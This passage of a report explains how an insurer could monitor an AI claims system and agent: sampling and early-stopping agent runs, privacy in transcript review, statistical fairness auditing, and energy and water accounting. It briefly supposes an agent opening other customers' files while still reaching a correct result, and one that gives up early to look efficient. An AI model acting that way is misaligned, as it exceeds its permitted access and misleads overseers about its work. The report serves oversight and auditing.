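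The number of actions an agent takes doesn't measure its quality either. In the tests on scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used software tools 3.6 times as often per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same (60% versus 59%), according to Artificial Analysis. However, if the same agent suddenly takes twice as many actions for the same kind of task, something has changed. Reviewers can sample runs the same way they sample messages, and include extra runs that involved payments or a blocked step.

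### Stopping a bad run early

An alarm about the overall error rate comes too late for a customer whose task is going wrong now. For single runs, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, convert a grader's scores for each step into an alarm that can stop the agent before it finishes. The method works like this:

1. Collect past runs, with a grader's score for every step and a label for whether the final result was correct.
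2. Use some of these runs to learn how scores develop in successful and unsuccessful runs.
3. After each step of a new run, estimate how much more likely its scores so far would be in an unsuccessful run than in a successful one.
4. Stop the run if this ratio passes a threshold.

If scores like those of the current run are eight times as common among failed runs as among successful ones, the ratio is 8. To set the threshold, the method finds the highest ratio that each successful run in the remaining data reached at any step, then picks a value that few of these highest ratios exceeded. The false-alarm guarantee therefore covers the whole run, however many steps it takes.

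The guarantee has two settings: α, the share of successful runs that the insurer is willing to stop by mistake, and δ, the chance that the threshold stops a larger share than that. The method needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) successful runs to set the threshold. With both settings at 5%, that is 59 runs. Reducing α to 1% raises the minimum to 299. With fewer runs, the method never raises an alarm, and an inattentive operator could take the lack of alarms as a sign that the model is working well.

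Sadhuka and colleagues found that their method detected more failures and controlled false alarms better than the alternatives they tried, across six datasets and three agents. On one dataset, stopping runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the text it would otherwise have generated and processed. The method worked with a few hundred labelled runs.

The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the labelled ones, so a new model needs a new set of labelled runs. The alarm predicts only whether the final result will be wrong, so it might not stop an agent that opens other customers' files on the way to a correct result. To prevent that, the insurer needs fixed permissions that block the action.

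### The privacy cost of reading conversations

Customers tell an insurer about illnesses, burglaries and divorces, and checking the assistant exposes those messages to more readers. Automated grading reduces the number of messages that employees read, but it can increase the number that are sent outside the insurer. In the example above, people read 300 messages while the grader processes 10,300. If another company runs the grader, that company receives all 10,300.

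Removing names and policy numbers protects privacy less than it seems to, because the rest of a message can still be sensitive. A customer might write, for example, that thieves broke in during her chemotherapy. Rao and colleagues cite an analysis of real chatbot conversations in which tools for detecting personal data mostly missed sensitive sexual content. They also cite a warning that the times and details of an agent's actions, which an incident report might include, could identify a user even if the agent's identifier doesn't. Reviewers often need the identifying details anyway, because they have to look up the claim to check whether a message quotes the right amount.

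Another approach is to summarise conversations in bulk. Anthropic's Clio, for example, shows patterns across many conversations instead of individual transcripts. Such a tool could reveal that many customers are asking about a deadline that doesn't exist, which a checklist probably wouldn't anticipate. But according to Rao and colleagues, Clio's developers warn that it can't definitively determine what users intended and that its findings may not apply to other AI systems.

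Summaries also tend to lose rare cases. If a tool reported only topics that came up in at least 50 conversations, it would leave out eight customers who received the same false promise. Summaries don't provide labels either, so the insurer can't calculate an error rate from them. The insurer can use summaries to decide where to look and still have a few trained people read the 300 random messages, under the same access rules as claim files. Once the complaint period has passed, it can delete the text and keep only the verdict, the reason and the model version.

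## Detecting discrimination

The insurer receives 18,000 claims a month from group A, its other customers, and 2,000 from group B. If errors fell in group A and rose by the same number in group B, the overall error rate would stay at 8%. The insurer therefore has to compare the groups directly. It can do this in several ways, which can give different results for the same claims.

### Three measures on one month of claims

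Suppose that for one month the insurer knew the correct answer for every claim:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Paid at once | 14,400 (80%) | 1,520 (76%) |
| Should have been paid at once | 14,400 | 1,600 |
| Wrongly delayed | 720 | 120 |
| Wrongly paid | 720 | 40 |
| All errors | 1,440 (8%) | 160 (8%) |

**The selection-rate ratio** is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the rate in the most favoured group. Here it is 76 / 80 = 0.95, which looks harmless. It measures unequal access to quick payment, whatever the cause, and requires no labels.

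**The gap in error rates** compares how often the model makes a particular mistake in each group. Of the claims that should have been paid at once, the model delayed 5% in group A and 7.5% in group B. An honest customer in group B was therefore 1.5 times as likely as one in group A to wait needlessly. This is the harm the insurer set out to prevent, but measuring it requires labels that show which claims should have been paid at once.

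**Calibration by group** measures whether the model's scores are equally reliable in each group. A rough check is to compare the share of investigated claims that deserved investigation, which was 80% in group A and 75% in group B. Poor calibration does most harm when staff act on the score itself, for example by investigating the highest-scoring claims most aggressively.

Improving one measure may not improve another. The insurer could raise the ratio to 1.00 by immediately paying 80 more group B claims, but if those claims all deserved investigation, no honest customer would be paid any sooner. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) trained a model to predict high incomes while selecting men and women at similar rates. The selection rates differed by 0.4 percentage points, but the share of high earners the model correctly identified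 differed by 32 points between men and women.

When the share of claims that deserve investigation differs between groups, an imperfect model generally can't have both calibrated scores and equal false positive and false negative rates. Suppose the model gave every claim a score of either 8% or 92%, the scores were exactly right in both groups, and 20% of group A's claims and 24% of group B's got the high score. The ratio would still be 0.95 and the overall error rate 8% in each group. But the model would wrongly delay 2.1% of the group A claims that should have been paid and 2.7% of those in group B, because more of group B's claims deserve investigation.

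The insurer also has to decide whether to compare groups within each type of claim. Suppose it immediately pays 60% of phone claims and 85% of all others in both groups. If phones make up 20% of group A's claims and 36% of group B's, the overall rates of immediate payment are again 80% and 76%. The difference disappears when the groups are compared within each type of claim. That is reassuring only if the insurer has a good reason to investigate so many phone claims.

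### Choosing before looking

*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls selecting one measure over another "a policy choice". Someone with authority over how the insurer treats its customers should make that choice before monitoring starts. Otherwise, a team that dislikes one result can usually find a measure that looks better. Using more measures also makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 40% chance of producing at least one.

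For this insurer, the gap in wrongful delays is the best main measure because it reflects the harm most directly. The selection-rate ratio can be an early indicator because it is available on the day of the decision.

### Small groups

With 2,000 group B claims a month, the 95% margin of error on the ratio is about ±0.024. If the true ratio is 0.95, the measured ratio will usually fall between about 0.93 and 0.97, so a warning level of 0.90 would almost never cause a false alarm.

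For a subgroup with only 100 claims a month, such as group B customers in one city, the margin grows to about 0.105. Even if the true ratio stayed at 0.95, the reading would fall below 0.90 in about one month in six. That is roughly two false alarms a year, or about 20 a year across ten such subgroups. Reading the ratio once a quarter, on 300 claims, would cut the rate to about one false alarm per subgroup every five years, but a real problem could then go unnoticed for three months.

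Labels are even scarcer, because staff re-review only about 50 group B claims each month, and only about 40 of those should have been paid at once. At a wrongful-delay rate of 7.5%, three of those 40 would have been delayed by mistake, compared with two at group A's rate of 5%. A difference of one claim is too small to show discrimination. With one month of re-reviews, the margin of error on the gap is about 8.5 percentage points. The insurer would need almost a year of re-reviews to reduce it to 2.5 points, the size of the gap itself, and even then would have only about a one in two chance of detecting the gap.

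If staff oversampled group B by re-reviewing another 200 of its claims each month, chosen at random, the margin would reach 2.5 points in about three months. As with the assistant's messages, analysts must weight the extra claims when they calculate the overall error rate.

Investigators' findings are evidence that takes less work to collect. They cover all 480 group B claims that the model flagged. In the example, 25% of those claims did not need investigation, compared with 20% in group A. After one month, the margin of error on that difference is about 4 points. However, investigators may be harder on one group.

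### Betting on a gap

Staff will check these figures repeatedly, so they need an anytime-valid test. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, adapt the betting method described earlier to compare two groups. For each pair of decisions, one from each group, staff multiply the imaginary account by

1 + λ × (A − B)

A is 1 if the model paid the group A claim at once and 0 if it didn't, and B is the same for the group B claim. λ (lambda) is the size of the bet. If λ is 0.1, the account grows by 10% when the model pays only the group A claim, shrinks by 10% when it pays only the group B claim, and otherwise stays the same. If the model pays both groups equally often, the bets are fair, and setting the alarm at 20 still limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

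At payment rates of 80% and 76%, the best fixed bet is about 0.12, and the account should reach 20 after about 1,300 pairs, or three weeks of group B claims. Nobody knows the best bet in advance, so the method adjusts λ after each pair based on earlier results, and the account takes somewhat longer to reach 20.

Most organisations will accept a small difference. Chugg and colleagues therefore subtract the tolerated gap from each bet, run one account for each direction, and raise an alarm when either reaches 40. If the insurer tolerated 2 points, detecting the 4-point difference would take about 6,300 pairs, or three months. The expected wait grows roughly with the inverse square of the excess over the tolerance, so a gap just above the tolerance can take years to detect.

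The same arithmetic supports oversampling. Detecting the gap in wrongful delays would take about 1,100 pairs of claims that should have been paid, even with no tolerance and the best bet. The ordinary re-review supplies about 40 such group B claims a month, so detection would take more than two years. The extra 200 re-reviews would shorten that to under six months.

Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on credit, census and health insurance data. Simple models produced gaps of about 3 points on the credit data and 6 points on the insurance data. They compared betting with a standard significance test repeated on each new batch of cases. Without a correction for repetition, the standard test was occasionally faster, but only when its false-alarm rate was above 50%. With the correction, it was usually slower than betting. In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair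 one after 400 steps. The corrected test then sometimes exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate, while betting stayed within it.

The method can also use data from uneven sampling, such as a sample with extra group B claims, if the insurer knows each claim's chance of selection. But if a gap opens and then closes again, the test may never raise an alarm.

### Monitors that update after every decision

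Researchers in software verification have developed runtime monitors, small programs that run alongside a system and update an estimate of the gap after each decision. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), the monitors took less than a millisecond per update in examples on bank lending and college admissions. Each update gives a range that should contain the true gap.

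A range can be 95% reliable at any one moment without being anytime-valid, which means 95% reliable across all moments together. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that a monitor giving only single-moment ranges will almost surely be wrong at some point if it runs long enough. The insurer should ask for anytime-valid ranges if an alarm has consequences, but they are much wider. By the formulas in Henzinger and colleagues' paper, 2,000 pairs of decisions would give the insurer a margin of about 6 points for a range that holds at a single moment and about 14 points for one that holds at every moment. Both margins are too wide to reveal a 4-point difference in payment rates. These general-purpose formulas are cautious, and they assume that the underlying rates don't change.

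Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, replayed screenings from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, by COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Their monitor compared how often the tool wrongly rated Black and white defendants as high-risk, and raised an alarm at a difference of 10 points. The difference passed that level within a month of the first usable outcomes. But those outcomes came two years after the screenings, because it took that long to establish that a defendant had not reoffended. In live use, the tool would have made unequal mistakes for more than two years before the alarm.

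This monitor handles small numbers by starting with imaginary cases. A simulated hiring test started with 24 imaginary applicants per group, half of them successful. The monitor raised no alarm about a fair system. When men had a 50% chance of a job and women 20%, it raised alarms continuously from about the 85th time step. The imaginary cases prevent early false alarms but hide real gaps in small groups. For example, if the insurer started a subgroup with 100 imaginary claims, 80% of them paid, and the model then paid only 60% of 100 real claims, the monitor would show a payment rate of 70%.

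### Audits from outside

A regulator or a model supplier's customer may be able to submit cases to the model but see only its decisions. Pitsiorlas and colleagues simulated such audits 20 times each, with a tolerance of 5 points and a limit of 4,000 queries. Their auditor submitted one case at a time and stopped once the evidence was strong enough either way.

| What the auditor compared | True gap | Average queries | Runs with the right verdict |
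|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, older census data | 17 points | 191 to 215 | 100% |
| Selection rates, newer census data | 9 points | 2,349 to 2,412 | 70% to 75% |
| Success rates among high earners, older data | 7.5 to 8.2 points | 2,492 to 2,751 | 20% to 30% |

Large gaps took little testing to find. When the gap was near the tolerance, most audits ended without a verdict, although a test that used all the available cases got the right answer every time on the success rates. The researchers don't claim exact error guarantees for their stopping rule. An insurer that commissions such an audit should record an inconclusive result as inconclusive, because an audit can fail to reach a verdict even when a model's gap is 50% above the tolerance.

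Letting the auditor see the model's raw internal scores sometimes reduced the number of queries needed. For one of the models on the newer census data, the average fell from 2,349 to 708. But those audits tested for differences in scores, which may not match differences in decisions, and seeing the scores brought no consistent benefit when the audits compared success rates.

Outsiders can check a system for discrimination without querying it if the law makes its decisions public. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to report each content-moderation decision to a public database. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) connected a monitor to this database and examined the Google Play Store's decisions in December 2025. The share of automated decisions was consistently above 90% for content in Italian and English. For German content, it often fell below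 80% but approached 100% at weekends.

The researchers suggest that some languages may have too few fluent human moderators. The weekend pattern fits this explanation, but the monitor measured only who made each decision, not whether it was right. The languages may also have different mixes of content. The insurer's selection-rate ratio has the same limitation, but this monitor works on a much larger scale, with Instagram alone adding about 5.5 million records a day.

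### Gaps that open after launch

A model that treated groups equally at approval may later stop doing so. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as "differential performance drift across subpopulations", meaning that a model's performance changes more for some groups than for others.

The best evidence comes from American veterans' hospitals. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used records of 1.74 million operations from 2013 to 2023. They trained models on the first year's data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured performance every quarter for the next ten years. They also tested versions that they recalibrated whenever overall performance got worse.

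Some gaps between groups widened and others narrowed. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but it fell faster for Black patients. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups but didn't close the gap. The accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three original models. Recalibration returned this gap to near its starting size in the readmission model, reduced its growth in the death model, and had no effect on it in the pneumonia model.

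The measures also gave conflicting results. In the original pneumonia model, the calibration gap between women and men narrowed because the predictions got worse for men. Recalibration then improved the predictions more for men, which restored the gap. Women accounted for only 9% of the operations, about the same as group B's share of claims, so an update that aims to improve the overall figure will mostly benefit the majority. The insurer should therefore compare the groups again after every retraining, even if the overall error rate has improved.

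Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They ran the models on past records, so no clinician acted on the predictions, and they tested many combinations of models and measures. Even with a large dataset, they had too few patients to study racial groups other than Black and white.

A gap can also change while a model's outputs stay the same. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied property valuations in Cook County, Illinois, which the county updates every three years and uses to set tax bills. Cheaper homes were overvalued relative to expensive ones. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods in the southern suburbs, but rose by only about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Prices therefore caught up with some of the excessive valuations, and Liu's measure of the disparity shrank by nearly a fifth before the county changed any valuations.

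A new machine-learning model introduced in those suburbs in 2023 brought no detectable improvement, although it had halved the disparity in Chicago two years earlier. This disparity is between cheap and expensive homes, so it isn't direct evidence about protected groups. But the insurer could easily have a similar problem. If its model treats repair bills above a fixed sum as suspicious, and garages raise their prices fastest where group B customers live, more of those customers' honest claims will be delayed.

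Liu concludes that audits should happen when the market changes instead of on a fixed schedule. New York City, by contrast, requires an audit of automated hiring tools every year, regardless of how much has changed. A sensible compromise is to keep the regular comparison and add another whenever prices, products or customers change unevenly between groups.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that if only the base rate (the share of positive cases) changes in each group, gaps in selection rates can change but gaps in error rates stay the same. Suppose the share of group B claims that deserve investigation rises from 20% to 25%, and the model remains exactly as accurate on each kind of claim. It would then pay about 72% of group B's claims at once, and the ratio would fall to just under 0.90. The insurer would get a warning even though honest customers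 were no more likely to wait. The insurer should still investigate, because a rise in recorded fraud may come from a change in how people record it.

### When nobody recorded the group

All these methods require knowing who belongs to group B, and many organisations don't.

The simplest solution is to ask customers which group they belong to, but the timing matters. Suppose the insurer surveys customers after their claims, and replies come from 50% of those it paid at once, 30% of those it investigated in group A and 20% of those it investigated in group B. Among those who reply, the share paid at once would be 87% in group A and 89% in group B, so group B would appear to do better even though it is the disadvantaged group. Asking when customers buy the policy avoids this problem, because no claims decision has yet affected their willingness to answer. The question should be voluntary, and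 the insurer should state clearly that the answer won't affect claims.

Linking claims to other records avoids a survey, but the records may be old, and matching may fail more often for people who have moved or whose names have several spellings. Outside data can also become unavailable. In July, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission proposed to stop requiring employers to report the make-up of their workforces (EEOC, 2026). Another option is to use area data, as Liu did by comparing neighbourhoods by their share of minority residents. This can show that an area has poor results, but it can't identify which residents are affected.

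Some organisations infer customers' groups from names and addresses. Random mistakes make a gap look smaller. If only 70% of the 2,000 customers that the insurer assigned to group B really belonged to it, a true ratio of 0.95 would appear as about 0.97. Other mistakes exaggerate the gap. If the insurer infers groups from postcodes, and the model is also more likely to flag claims from those postcodes, the insurer will identify the group B customers who fare worst and miss the rest. It should check the inferred groups against a sample of customers who have stated theirs, and compare how often the inference is wrong for paid and for investigated claims.

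Paired test cases don't require data on which groups real customers belong to. Staff copy a claim, change only a detail associated with the group, such as the name, and submit both versions. Suppose that, out of 400 pairs, the model investigates only the group B version in 18 pairs and only the group A version in four. Chance alone would produce a result this lopsided less than 1% of the time, so this is good evidence that the model reacts to the name. The test can't detect harm from real differences between the groups' claims, such as more phone claims or fewer receipts, so real outcomes still need to be compared even if the test finds no problem.

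### Sensitive data under Article 4a

European data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion, health and some other characteristics. An organisation may therefore need these data to detect discrimination but have no clear right to use them. Data on sex and age do not get this special protection, although ordinary data protection rules still apply to them.

Article 4a of the amended AI Act, *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, allows providers of high-risk systems to "exceptionally" process such data for this purpose, but only as far as is strictly necessary and with safeguards for people's rights. Providers must meet every condition the article lists, the first of which is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough to detect and correct bias effectively. A provider should therefore try paired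 tests and less sensitive data first, and record why they weren't enough.

The original Act already had an exception for high-risk systems in Article 10. The Commission's proposal for the amendment extended this exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies responded in January 2026 that such processing should still have to be strictly necessary and have a clearly defined scope. The insurer's claims model is very probably not high-risk, so the insurer needs legal advice on whether the final article covers the model before collecting any data on this basis.

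### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical threshold for discrimination comes from American employment law. Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978 (NT Lakis, *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*). Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Agencies use the rule to decide which cases deserve attention. It has never been a legal definition of discrimination, and an employer whose ratio is above 0.80 can still lose a case.

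It would be a poor limit for the insurer, both because claims aren't job applications and because it would allow too large a gap between the groups. With group A's payment rate at 80%, the ratio reaches 0.80 only when group B's rate falls to 64%. The model would then be investigating 36% of group B's claims, compared with 20% of group A's, and 240 more group B customers would be waiting each month than now.

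The rule is part of the disparate impact doctrine, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. The US federal government has largely turned against this doctrine. In April 2025, an executive order made enforcing it a low priority for agencies. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they allow liability "based on disparate effects alone" (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News).

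Other agencies followed:

- The Education Department rescinded its rule on disparate impact in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the 1978 guidelines from federal hiring rules on 31 July.
- The Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported.
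- The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines themselves. The National Law Review gave November 2026 as the projected date for final action and January 2027 for the change to take effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review.

None of this repeals a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, the Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts, and workers can still sue. NT Lakis expects the change to federal hiring rules to have little practical effect on private employers. State law can also differ, as Colorado's insurance rules do. EU law still prohibits indirect discrimination by race or sex in access to goods and services, unless the practice is objectively justified. An organisation that stopped measuring group differences because of policy changes in Washington could therefore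 lose the evidence it needs to defend itself elsewhere.

### What a parity figure can hide

Critics object that groups can have equal figures and still be treated unfairly, because the labels may be biased. In the example, the model wrongly delayed 120 honest customers in group B. If reviewers agreed with the model and recorded 42 of them as deserving investigation, the measured rate of wrongful delay would fall from 7.5% to 5%, the same as group A's. The dashboard would then show no gap, and those 42 customers would also have a false suspicion on file.

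The rules may also be unjust. Suppose the insurer requires an original receipt for every item, and group B customers buy second-hand more often. A model that applies the rule perfectly makes no errors by the insurer's definition, but these customers still wait. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly designed audit can certify a system as fair while hiding problems such as where its data came from.

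The selection-rate ratio uses no labels, so the 42 false labels wouldn't change it. A low ratio alongside equal error rates is therefore a reason to check the reviewers for bias. The insurer can have a second reviewer judge some claims with names and addresses removed, and compare how often customers in each group win appeals. If the bias in the labels is stable, the insurer will usually still see a sudden change in the gap. A bias that was present at approval is harder to find, because it is part of the baseline.

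Someone has to ask whether the receipt requirement is worth the burden it puts on honest people, because better statistics won't fix an unjust rule. Complaints are more likely than charts to prompt people to ask this.

The Justice Department's lawyers make the opposite objection, that liability for unequal effects pressures employers to make decisions by race. An insurer that changed individual decisions just to reach a ratio of 1.00 would be open to a similar criticism. It can avoid this by looking for the cause of a gap, such as a faulty input or an unnecessary rule, and correcting that for everyone. Some gaps will have an acceptable explanation. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* argues that differences between any groups deserve ethical consideration, including those that favour a disadvantaged group, but that they don't all carry equal weight.

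## Measuring environmental harm

A running model harms the environment in three main ways. Its computers use electricity, cooling them and generating their power consumes water, and manufacturing them causes emissions. The insurer can rarely meter any of this itself, so it has to rely on estimates, which vary greatly depending on what they include.

### From one claim to a carbon figure

*Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025), a review of measurement methods, describes the usual way to calculate carbon emissions. Multiplying the hardware's power draw by its running time gives the energy used for computing. Multiplying that energy by the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE) adds cooling and other losses. PUE is the building's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computers. Multiplying the total by the grid's carbon intensity, the CO2 emitted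 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), gives the emissions.

Suppose the insurer's model uses 5 watt-hours (Wh) per claim, as much as a 10-watt bulb uses in half an hour. With an overhead factor of 1.2 and a grid that emits 400 g of CO2 per kWh, a month looks like this:

1. Computing: 20,000 claims × 5 Wh = 100 kWh
2. With building overhead: 100 kWh × 1.2 = 120 kWh
3. Carbon: 120 kWh × 400 g = 48 kg of CO2

All three inputs are uncertain. *Beyond PUE* (Sultana and Ahmed, 2026) cites an industry survey that found an average overhead factor of 1.56, which would raise the insurer's total to 62 kg. The grid matters more because its carbon intensity varies several-fold between regions.

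The measured energy per claim depends on where the measurement is taken. Software can read the power of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, but this leaves out the rest of the server. In tests on one type of machine, *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that GPUs drew only 55% to 59% of the system's power. A meter on the whole building covers all the equipment but can't separate the insurer's model from everything else running there. Energy used between claims also counts, and a server that draws 200 watts all month uses 144 kWh even if it spends most of that time waiting.

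Running a model consumes water both to cool the data centre and to generate its electricity. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) estimates that 472 very large American data centres use about 116 billion kWh a year, which consumes about 74 billion litres of water for cooling and another 226 billion for electricity generation. At those average rates, the insurer's 120 kWh would consume about 77 litres at the data centre and 234 litres at power stations. The power-station figure is less certain, because researchers disagree about how much of the evaporation from reservoirs to attribute to hydropower.

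The insurer's share of manufacturing emissions usually adds less. Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, attributes about 2.8% of the emissions from serving a mid-sized language model to making and transporting servers, and 1.3% to building the data centre. Together, these would add about 2 kg to the insurer's 48 kg. These shares are larger on a clean grid, where electricity causes fewer emissions, and on a server that does little work during its lifetime.

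### Why efficiency isn't enough

If the number of claims triples to 60,000 a month while an update halves the energy per claim to 2.5 Wh, emissions per claim fall from 2.4 g to 1.2 g. Total monthly emissions still rise by 50%, from 48 kg to 72 kg. A dashboard that tracked only efficiency would not show this increase.

Total emissions can also mislead. If a storm doubles the number of claims, emissions double even though nothing is wrong with the model. If claims fall, the insurer may not notice that an update has made the model wasteful. The insurer therefore needs to track both emissions per claim, to see whether the model has become wasteful, and total emissions, to measure the harm.

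The two can also be linked through the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper or more convenient, so people use more of it. If an update makes the model cheaper to run and the insurer therefore starts reassessing every claim each night, the update has caused some of the growth in the total.

### Google's measurement

The most detailed public figures from a commercial AI service come from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, used the company's own power readings for its Gemini assistant. They estimated that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh:

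| Part of the system | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 Wh |
| Machines kept idle in reserve | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and other building overhead | 0.02 Wh |

The boundary leaves out training, data storage, users' devices and the networks outside Google's data centres. Many earlier studies used a narrower boundary, which counts only the working chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres. With that boundary, the figure falls to 0.10 Wh, so the same service appears to use less than half as much energy. The insurer should therefore check what each supplier's figure includes before comparing them.

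Elsworth and colleagues also estimated that a prompt uses 0.26 millilitres of water and causes emissions of 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent, including a share of the emissions from hardware manufacture. Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, researchers whose earlier estimates the study cites, have criticised these figures on several grounds.

Google compared its median with others' averages and didn't publish the data behind it, according to PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information*. Google's paper does explain the method, which ranks the company's models by average energy per prompt and reports the average for the model that handles the middle prompt. Elsworth and colleagues chose a median because a few very demanding prompts would distort an average. A median is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but it can't be multiplied by the number of prompts to get a total. If 90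 prompts use 0.3 Wh each and 10 use 150 Wh each, multiplying the median by 100 gives 30 Wh, while the true total is 1,527 Wh.

**Purchased clean energy.** The carbon figure is "market-based", which credits Google for the clean electricity it buys. On this basis, Google's electricity caused 94 g of CO2 per kWh in 2024. The "location-based" figure, which reflects the grids where the data centres are, was 345 g. Using it would raise the estimate per prompt from 0.03 g to about 0.09 g. The gap is wider for the whole company. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* lists Alphabet's 2025 emissions from purchased energy as 2.8 million tonnes market-based and 15.1 million location-based.

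Credit for buying clean power has some basis, because the purchases can help to fund new wind and solar farms. But if purchases only have to match consumption over a year, a company can count midday solar power against electricity it used at night. According to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*, Google began using certificates that match by the hour in 2025, in line with a proposed change to the main corporate accounting rules. The insurer should record both figures but judge its model by the location-based one, because a supplier's new contract can lower the market-based figure without reducing electricity use.

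Google's estimate of water use per Gemini prompt counted only the water its data centres consumed, but Google compared it with Ren's highest total, which included water for generating electricity (Digital Watch's *Google claims Gemini uses less water and energy per text prompt*). At the American averages above, power stations would add about 0.5 millilitres per prompt and nearly triple Google's figure. Ren's objection to the comparison is therefore fair, but the corrected figure is still far below the 45 to 50 millilitres in some earlier estimates.

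PC Gamer also reported the objection that the study leaves out images and video. Google hasn't filled these gaps. On its mid-2026 web page, *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, Google still relies on the 2025 analysis and warns that energy per prompt may change and that nobody has independently verified the estimates.

Google's resource use and emissions have risen even as its AI has become more efficient. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Yet Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's electricity use rose by 37% in 2025, its water consumption by 34% and its emissions by 18%. Most of the rise in emissions came from manufacturing AI hardware, which a measure of electricity per prompt wouldn't include. The totals cover all of Google's business, so they don't show how much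 of the growth was due to Gemini.

### Reasoning models and agents

The footprint of a text prompt in 2025 is a poor guide to that of newer kinds of work. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) adjusts 134 published estimates to a common boundary of servers plus building overhead. The last two columns of the table below apply some of the results to 20,000 tasks a month on the insurer's grid.

| Task | Energy per task (range) | Energy a month | CO2 a month |
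|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a text with a small model | 0.0023 Wh (0.0011–0.0034) | 0.05 kWh | 18 g |
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh (0.16–0.99) | 6.8 kWh | 2.7 kg |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh (1.1–34) | 94 kWh | 38 kg |
| Task delegated to a coding agent | 150 Wh (60–290) | 3,000 kWh | 1,200 kg |

The insurer's assumed 5 Wh per claim is therefore about right for a language model that reasons through each claim. A conventional fraud model would probably use far less.

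The evidence is much better for chat than for agents. Five independent estimates for ordinary commercial chat services fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Most of the estimates for reasoning come from a single modelling study, and the figure for agents comes from one analyst's usage records. No provider discloses how much energy an agent needs to reread stored text, so the figure for agents also depends on an assumption about that amount.

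That assumption matters because most of what agents process is text they have already read. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) examined the logs of coding agents and found that stored text accounted for 94.8% of the tokens (word fragments) they processed. When an agent delegated work to other agents, the main record undercounted the other agents' tokens tenfold because it included only their last step. An insurer that estimates energy use from such records could miss most of it.

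Direct measurements can be higher still. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, an agent used about 830 Wh to complete one task from a software repair test, compared with 87 Wh for a model solving a hard maths problem. The machine ran only one agent at a time. A commercial service saves energy by processing many requests together, so it would probably use less than 830 Wh for the same task.

Agents also use energy on attempts that fail. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) describes a measure that accounts for this by dividing the energy of all attempts by the number of goals achieved. If the insurer's assistant attempts 100 tasks at 150 Wh each and completes 75, it uses 200 Wh per completed task. This is a better indicator of efficiency than energy per request, which can fall just because the model gives up early.

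### Two standards for measurement

The Green Software Foundation, an industry body, ratified a method called SCI for AI in late 2025. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has a broader method, ITU-T L.1801, which the European standards body ETSI also publishes as ES 204 135. *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026), the Coalition for Sustainable AI's February map of standards, lists L.1801 as published. The descriptions below draw on that map, the Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* and the G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026).

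| | SCI for AI | ITU-T L.1801 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Grams of CO2 per unit of work, such as a token or a decision | Several categories of environmental impact |
| What it counts | Emissions from energy and hardware | Energy and raw materials over the full life cycle |
| Training and use | Separate scores for the provider and the user | Both |
| Main gap for the insurer | No water, no total | Needs data that suppliers may not share |

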